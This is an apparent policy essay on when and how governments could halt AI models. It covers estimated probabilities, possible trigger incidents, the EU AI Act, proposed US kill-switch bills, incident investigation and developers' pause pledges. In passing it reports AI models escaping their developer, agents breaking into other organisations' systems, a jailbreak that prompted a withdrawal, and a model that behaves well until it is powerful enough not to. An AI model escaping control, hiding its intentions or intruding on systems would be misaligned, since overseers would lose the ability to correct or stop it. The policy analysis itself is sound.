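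Open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers needed to run them, make a general shutdown less useful. A government can order a company to disable a model that runs on the company's computers, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. A general shutdown would therefore remove the models whose developers can watch for misuse and leave copies that nobody watches. Congress or the president could ban those copies too, but a ban would be harder to enforce on private computers.

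Heninger points out that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, so a government needs the cooperation of very few firms. This helps a government prevent larger models but does little to stop existing ones, because chips already installed in a data centre keep working. For deployed models, it matters more that few companies operate the most capable ones. One letter took two models offline in an evening, and a dozen letters could probably take the rest offline.

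The main obstacle in the United States is therefore political. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress hurried to respond when the heads of the leading AI companies urged regulation in September. Later that month, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The ban was aimed at systems companies might build next rather than the chatbots voters were already using. Governments were similarly much more willing to stop new reactors than working ones after nuclear accidents.

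One can also estimate the chance of a general stop by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the chance that a government responds that way. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Those figures imply about a 16 percent chance by 2031, or 3 to 4 percent a year. If one such disaster in ten led a major government to stop every frontier model, the chance of a general stop would be 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. The one in ten is a guess and may be too high, since most accidents that led to closures closed only part of the industry involved.

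These figures suggest the following rough chances for the coming year.

| Event | Chance in the coming year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A product block in at least one country | Over 95% | Governments cancel or block some AI product every year |
| A model withdrawal in at least one country, for any reason | 40–60% | Two to six cases in four years |
| A model withdrawal in the United States | 10–25% | One case, and officials now have other ways to apply pressure |
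| A model withdrawal that public anger forces | About 10% | No clear case so far, but many countries where it could happen |
| A general stop in a major country | About 1% | No precedent, no substitutes and little political support |

The last figure could reasonably be three times as high or a third as high. It is still far below the 1 in 6 from Laplace's rule, mainly because of the lack of substitutes, which the rule ignores. The chances of the smaller events depend mostly on what officials decide in private, so they could change within a week.

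### What kind of incident could set one off

Some people who want to halt frontier development immediately argue against waiting for a warning shot, because most of the likely ones would change little. They set eight conditions for a warning shot to work. It must be likely to occur, and early enough to leave time to act. It must make a visceral impression and do so suddenly, because people get used to harm that builds up. It must surprise people, or they will treat it as more of what they already expected. They must blame AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and respond with hostility to further AI development rather than by demanding more AI. Finally, someone well placed to promote a workable policy must have one ready.

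A pandemic engineered with an AI model's help would shock people but might not trigger a shutdown. Scientists still dispute where Covid came from, and it would be even harder to prove that a chatbot had contributed to a new virus. The developer might not have kept the conversations, might prefer to hide them, or might find only fragments because the culprit had used several models. Governments would also be using AI to design vaccines and watch for outbreaks, so many people might conclude that the world needed more of it.

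*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* more confidently predicts "a near shutdown" of AI research if the press could blame millions of deaths on one technology company's laboratory. It argues that Covid left no obvious industry to punish, whereas Three Mile Island did, and strict regulation followed even though the accident may have killed nobody. Several replies call this prediction too confident. One describes a nuclear warhead going off in a city, after which experts argue for a year over whether hackers, terrorists or an AI were responsible. Another predicts that a large disaster would bring strong rules but a small one would not, and that small ones are more likely. A third points out that after Three Mile Island, regulation fell on civilian reactors while military nuclear programmes continued, so the public might lose access to AI after a disaster while the laboratories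 carried on.

Military uses of AI do not fit the conditions for an abrupt shutdown well. Armies adopt AI gradually and keep much of it secret. The American military began developing Maven, a system for analysing battlefield data, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 of its personnel now use it with little public alarm. If a breakthrough in drone software let one aircraft defeat ten, the generals who saw it would ask for more funding. Film of armed robots facing a crowd of citizens would disturb the public much more. But viewers might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI in general, and they have already seen years of drone footage from Ukraine.

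Cyberattacks on power, water or fuel are the most likely of these candidates, and people can usually tell when attackers have used AI, because almost all serious attackers now do. But the public is used to cyberattacks, which makes them weaker triggers. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours in 2015, few people outside the security field remembered it for long. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 made a deeper impression because American drivers queued for petrol. An AI-assisted attack would probably have to disrupt daily life on at least that scale to turn public opinion against AI. Even then, companies would offer AI as the best defence, and if a hostile government was responsible, people would direct much of their anger at that government.

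The historical halts fit these conditions only partly. Fukushima was sudden, frightening and plainly nuclear, and it happened early enough for other countries to act. This was as true for France as for Germany, but only Germany closed much of its nuclear fleet within days. The two countries' political situations differed. Among other things, Germany had already passed a phase-out law once and had a strong party that wanted it back. This corresponds to the last of the eight conditions, the ready policy. The scenarios were not graded on it because it doesn't depend on the event. Judging by the nuclear record, it may matter more than most of the others.

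Europe's halt of GM crops is a harder test of the eight conditions, because there was no accident, only alarms that were mostly about other things, such as mad cow disease. The conditions implied that the crops would not be halted, so they are too strict as a guide to whether something will be. Japan suspended its recommendation of the HPV vaccine without a fault in the vaccine, and the public learned of the jailbreak behind the June order only after the models were gone. However, the conditions describe what it would take to produce an *effective* response to a catastrophic danger, which is much more demanding than a halt, and Europe's moratorium left imports of GM animal feed largely alone.

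Asking who has the power to stop the technology, and what its users would switch to, would have predicted these cases better, but the conditions leave out both questions. On that basis, a minor incident involving a single model can be enough to get it withdrawn if the incident alarms an office like the Commerce Department. A general shutdown requires a danger that appears to affect every model, because otherwise officials can remove one and leave the others running.

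AI could also lose acceptance as GM crops did, through alarm over problems that have little to do with the most dangerous models. People are already angry about electricity bills, lost jobs and fake sexual images. Nobody can predict which complaint would spread, because small differences in who speaks up first can decide whether protest spreads. Harrison found that campaigners against GM crops talked more about injustice than risk and attacked particular companies, and that groups which had organised years earlier were ready when the news turned in their favour.

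In Europe, supermarkets were the first to give in to the backlash against GM food, because they sold it under their own names. The AI equivalents are the schools, employers, banks and phone makers that offer someone else's model under their own brand. They could drop a controversial product long before any government acted, and polls of the general public might not predict it. But British supermarkets could replace GM soya with ordinary soya at almost no cost, whereas a bank that drops one AI model will most likely buy another rather than stop using AI.

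## What should safety rules settle before a sudden halt comes?

On 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on stopping dangerous AI. The core of one, the FRONTIER Act, came from a 269-page discussion draft that predated the disclosure. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, turning the draft into a bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a congressman wanted to add language to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

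The political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after years of interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop separately. Specialists refine their favourite proposals for years while nobody in power is interested. When a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", officials need something to adopt and rarely have time to invent it, so they choose from existing proposals.

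Thomas Birkland applied a similar idea to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later, drawing on bills that had stalled. Hurricanes changed policy much less, which Birkland attributes partly to the lack of a comparable group of experts pressing for reform.

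A proposal can be ready and still fail. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in Washington's debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its first Mythos model. By mid-September the Senate had a ban on superintelligence, a safety bill and a promised "kill switch" bill to consider, but senators expected none of them to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials who do act in a hurry will use whatever rules are available. In June they used an export rule, which cut off everyone's access to two models.

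### Four decisions to make in advance

Safety rules should first settle who may order a halt. A regulator can act within hours but may share the blame for approving the product. A minister answers to voters and may act to please them. A judge is more independent but usually needs someone else to bring the evidence. One workable compromise is the procedure Italy's data-protection authority used against ChatGPT, in which one official signed an urgent order and colleagues had to confirm it afterwards.

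Rules should also specify what a halt can cover. The smallest useful target is a single feature, such as an agent's ability to change live computer systems without a person's approval. The next is a model, then everything one developer sells. Halting all of a developer's products makes sense if the company has hidden safety information. The largest target is all training of frontier models. A sensible default is to stop the smallest target that contains the suspected fault, and to widen the order if investigators can't find the fault there. Developers have to build the controls for narrower halts beforehand, since a company that can't separate one group of users from another will cut off both.

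The third decision is what evidence ends the halt. Aviation and medicine show the value of a written, achievable test. For AI, the test could be whether outside testers can get past the repaired safeguard, with a deadline for officials to rule on the results. Without a deadline, an official who fears blame could keep asking for more tests, because nobody can prove that a model has no remaining flaws.

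Finally, the rules have to protect users who can't quickly do without the model. When the FDA halts a drug trial, patients normally stop taking the drug, but the agency can let some continue if stopping would endanger them. An AI regulator could likewise keep a list of hospitals and emergency services that get extra time, or an older model, when a newer one goes offline. American hospitals must already plan for losing access to electronic patient data, and since January 2025 EU banks have needed an exit plan for technology suppliers that support critical functions. But these plans won't help much if the backup runs on the same AI model.

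### What the law allows

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can request safeguards instead if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a "systemic risk", roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

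Of the four decisions, the EU law handles the first two well, because it names the authority and lets it choose among several degrees of restriction. It is weaker on the other two, because Article 93 has no test for ending a halt and no exception for hospitals. The Commission may, however, accept a developer's promises and make them binding, which can prevent a halt. The law also works through the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping a training run or a model that a company uses only internally.

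The United States has no equivalent law. By early December 2026, there were three serious bills to create one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although a Senate draft from three months earlier would have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

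The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only bipartisan bill of the three, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. Its sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

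Two narrower proposals deal mainly with the kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act, the other bill of 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would leave the decision to a judge, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

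| Law or proposal | Who could order a halt | What it could stop | Danger it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | A general-purpose model on the EU market | Enough to make the measure "necessary and appropriate" |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | Dangerous frontier models | Catastrophic risk, as the July text defined it |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Release of any advanced model without approval | None, since approval comes first |
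| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | A release, or a model in an emergency | Serious and immediate danger, for emergency orders |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | An AI system, by slowing it or shutting it down | Ability to cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge in Washington, D.C. | Release or use of a model | Imminent threat of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to over 50 people |

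The exact definition of the danger will decide many cases. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

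In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic found that rival models could do what the jailbreak had shown. If those models were on public sale, the help was arguably "publicly available" and Fable 5 posed no catastrophic risk under this definition. But the definition's separate exemption for information people can find elsewhere covers only sources "other than a foundation model", so the rivals' answers would not qualify. Lawyers for both sides could have cited the definition. Congress could settle the point in a sentence, and doing so would be far easier before the next jailbreak than during it.

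The July text also contains a possible restart test. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. European regulators made a similar judgement about the AstraZeneca vaccine within days, but they had counts of clots and Covid deaths. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI catastrophe, so a test tied to the fault that prompted the halt would be easier to apply.

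### Finding the cause

A halt can only be narrow if someone quickly finds out what went wrong. In American aviation, the FAA decides whether planes may fly, and the NTSB investigates accidents but can't ground anything. Investigators therefore never have to defend their own approval of an aircraft. The law also keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to cooperate.

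AI has nothing so established. The United States came closest with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Schiff (2026) favours independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, and the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would do similar work. Both groups would already know the systems when an accident happened. But evaluators who had approved a model would be judging their own work, so a separate body should still investigate.

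In an AI accident, most of the evidence is in the developer's records, including the instructions an agent received, what it did and which version was running. A company may routinely delete these records or have reasons to show only some of them, as California's regulator suspected in the Cruise case. The rules therefore need to make developers preserve records from the moment of an incident. The July FRONTIER Act would have required developers to report critical safety incidents, which include theft of a model's weights and loss of control. It would also have required large developers to report catastrophic risks, even from models they used only internally. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

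A restart does not have to wait for the full investigation, as the DC-10's return to service showed. An AI regulator could lift a halt once it had a good enough explanation, provided it could halt the model again if the full report contradicted that explanation.

### What developers have promised

Developers can halt their own models faster than any government can, and several have promised to do so in some circumstances. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Anthropic had gone further in 2023 by adopting a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities.

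Competition has weakened these promises. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause in February 2026, reasoning that pausing alone would not make the world safer if others carried on. That reasoning is plausible, but it applies whenever a pause would be expensive, which is when a promise to pause matters.

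Law could make the promises harder to drop. The July FRONTIER Act would have obliged large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, including the thresholds they use to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. The bill reserves its strictest duties for "very large" developers, which spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years. For the smallest of these, the fine would be about a ninth of a year's AI spending. That is a substantial fine, but a company that expected to win the market by carrying on might pay it. A developer could also avoid the fine by weakening its framework first, as long as it published a justification within 30 days.

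In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj suggests that AI companies should regulate one another, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. AI companies have less reason to do this than the nuclear operators had, because a halt at one company can help the others. In June, for example, Anthropic's rivals could pick up its customers.

### A serious outage, handled two ways

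Bhardwaj names the failure of a power grid, water system or health system as the sort of accident to fear. Suppose an AI agent manages network settings for a firm that hosts software for hospitals, ambulance services and banks. It makes a faulty change that spreads through the network. Ambulance dispatchers go back to paper, and hospitals in three states lose patient records for 14 hours. The cause could be the model itself, the broad permissions the firm gave it, or an attacker who gave it false instructions. Several hundred other hospitals use the same model to draft medical notes, a use unrelated to the accident.

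When officials have to improvise a response to an AI accident, the model's name is in the headlines by noon. They look for a legal power to act, and the nearest one may have been written for exports or consumer protection. Their order covers the whole model because nobody has defined anything smaller. Hospitals that had no part in the accident lose their note-drafting that evening, while a competing agent with the same wide permissions keeps running at another hosting firm. A week later the developer says it has fixed the problem, but officials have no agreed way to check, and pressure from an election or a grieving family may determine how long they wait to lift the order.

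In a prepared response, the developer reports the outage to a duty officer within hours and preserves its logs. The officer suspends every agent's power to change live networks without human approval, whoever made the agent, but lets agents continue drafting notes. Within two days, investigators identify a provisional cause. If the cause was the agents' permissions, the suspension ends for each firm that has tightened them. If it was the model, the suspension widens, and hospitals on the protected list get three days to move to an older version.

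Preparation also lets officials act on weaker evidence, because a cheaper halt is justified at a lower risk. Halting the agents is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from letting them run, which is the chance that they cause a second outage multiplied by the cost of that outage. Suppose, hypothetically, that a second outage would cost $500 million. If withdrawing the whole model costs $100 million, officials should wait until the chance of an outage exceeds 20 percent. If suspending the one feature costs $10 million, they should act once it exceeds 2 percent.

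A plan can also fail to cover the accident that happens. The outage in this example might fall outside the July FRONTIER Act. An agent that brings down a network by mistake has not attacked anyone, helped with a weapon or evaded control, and most of the cost would be lost business rather than damaged property. Officials who relied on the Act's definition would still have to improvise. Regular exercises with invented accidents would expose such gaps, as they do for banks and airports.

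### Could politicians misuse the switch?

A president could use an emergency power to punish a company that had refused a favour, or to help a competitor. This is plausible, since the June order hit a company that was already quarrelling with the administration. A law that makes halts quick and respectable might also make them more common.

The usual reply is that the government can already order a halt, as the June order showed, and a new law could require written grounds and limit how long an order lasts. One model is the temporary restraining order used in American courts. A judge can issue one within hours, but if the other side had no chance to be heard, it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The reply holds only if the new law replaces the old powers. If Congress adds a careful procedure but leaves the export rules alone, an administration in a hurry can still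 use those rules instead.

Anthropic's draft addresses misuse most directly, by requiring a judge and a very high threshold, which none of the AI halts so far would clearly have met. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Requiring a judge need not cause much delay, since a judge ordered the DC-10 grounded before the FAA was willing to. The threshold is the bigger problem, because evidence of such a large danger may become clear only after the harm is done. It would be better to set a low threshold for short, narrow halts and a high one for long or broad halts.

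### Models that nobody has released

Some people think the most dangerous models are those still in training or used only by their developer, and halting products does not stop those. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, warn that a ban on deployment could make things worse. Investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end or worked to overturn it. When it ended, much more capable models would be released all at once, without the gradual testing that ordinary use provides.

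That warning applies more to a long ban than to a halt of a few weeks, but it is a good reason to let an order cover training. Stopping a training run takes nothing away from existing users, and the developer can save its progress and resume later. The company and its investors bear the cost. It is hard to know that a dangerous run is under way, so regulators would need access to the company beforehand.

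The SAFE AI Act goes furthest here. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and officials could limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Some people in the industry have asked for something similar. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, have signed the July statement on pacing AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

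### Does preventing accidents backfire?

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that humanity's survival may depend on a lasting ban on research into more capable AI, and that the public will support one only after it has seen AI do serious harm. They object that safety work that prevents small accidents removes those warnings, and suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

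Well-aimed halts may also weaken public pressure. In 1986 the Dutch and Swiss governments postponed a few reactors after Chernobyl, and protest soon faded. A quick, narrow halt of an AI agent might likewise satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded much stronger rules.

Preventing accidents also makes a ban less likely, and how much that matters depends on how likely each accident is to produce one. Suppose safety work cuts the number of serious accidents from ten to five. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of leading to a lasting ban, the chance of a ban falls from 40 percent to 23 percent, a large loss for anyone who thinks a ban essential. If each has a 0.5 percent chance, it falls only from about 5 percent to 2.5 percent, and without the safety work five more accidents would hurt people. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers and no country banned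 frontier research, which suggests the lower figure.

In their published reply, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. They also doubt that this strategy would work. The industry can present a small accident as a glitch it has fixed, and a huge one may come too late. If a dangerous model behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to, there may be no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they used it to argue for a ban.

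The reply is persuasive on accidents, but its alternative has much the same flaw. Sterri and Skjelbred would allow or even speed up job automation so that angry workers demand a ban. They consider this less objectionable because society generally accepts that firms may replace workers with machines. They also concede that the plan might fail if the public learned of it.

A less drastic way to keep the warnings is to require developers to report near misses and investigators to publish what they find, so that the public can learn of a danger before it kills anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could fairly answer that a report won't produce a ban, because it frightens people less than a disaster does. It can still provide the evidence for stricter rules.

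### Overreaction and delay

Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025) recommends a central system for reporting AI incidents, and says government and companies should agree on responsibilities and response plans before a crisis. This advice holds up better than the article's comparison with nuclear power, which cites an analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. The comparison overstates what accidents did, at least in the United States, where reactor orders had collapsed before the 1979 accident. Industry advocates nonetheless fear that one disaster could set AI back in the same way, and companies that fear a blanket ban have good reason to help plan a narrower halt.

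Campaigners worry that this design work will use up the time in which rules could still help, and Congress's slow pace supports their concern. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

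Under the same bill, officials could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, well before the standards and inspections are in place. This is risky because for more than a year they could stop a model without the tests meant to identify which one to stop. Some preparation doesn't have to wait for Congress. Hospitals can find out which of their systems depend on a single model, developers can build switches for individual features, and the Commerce Department can publish the test it would apply before letting a halted model return.
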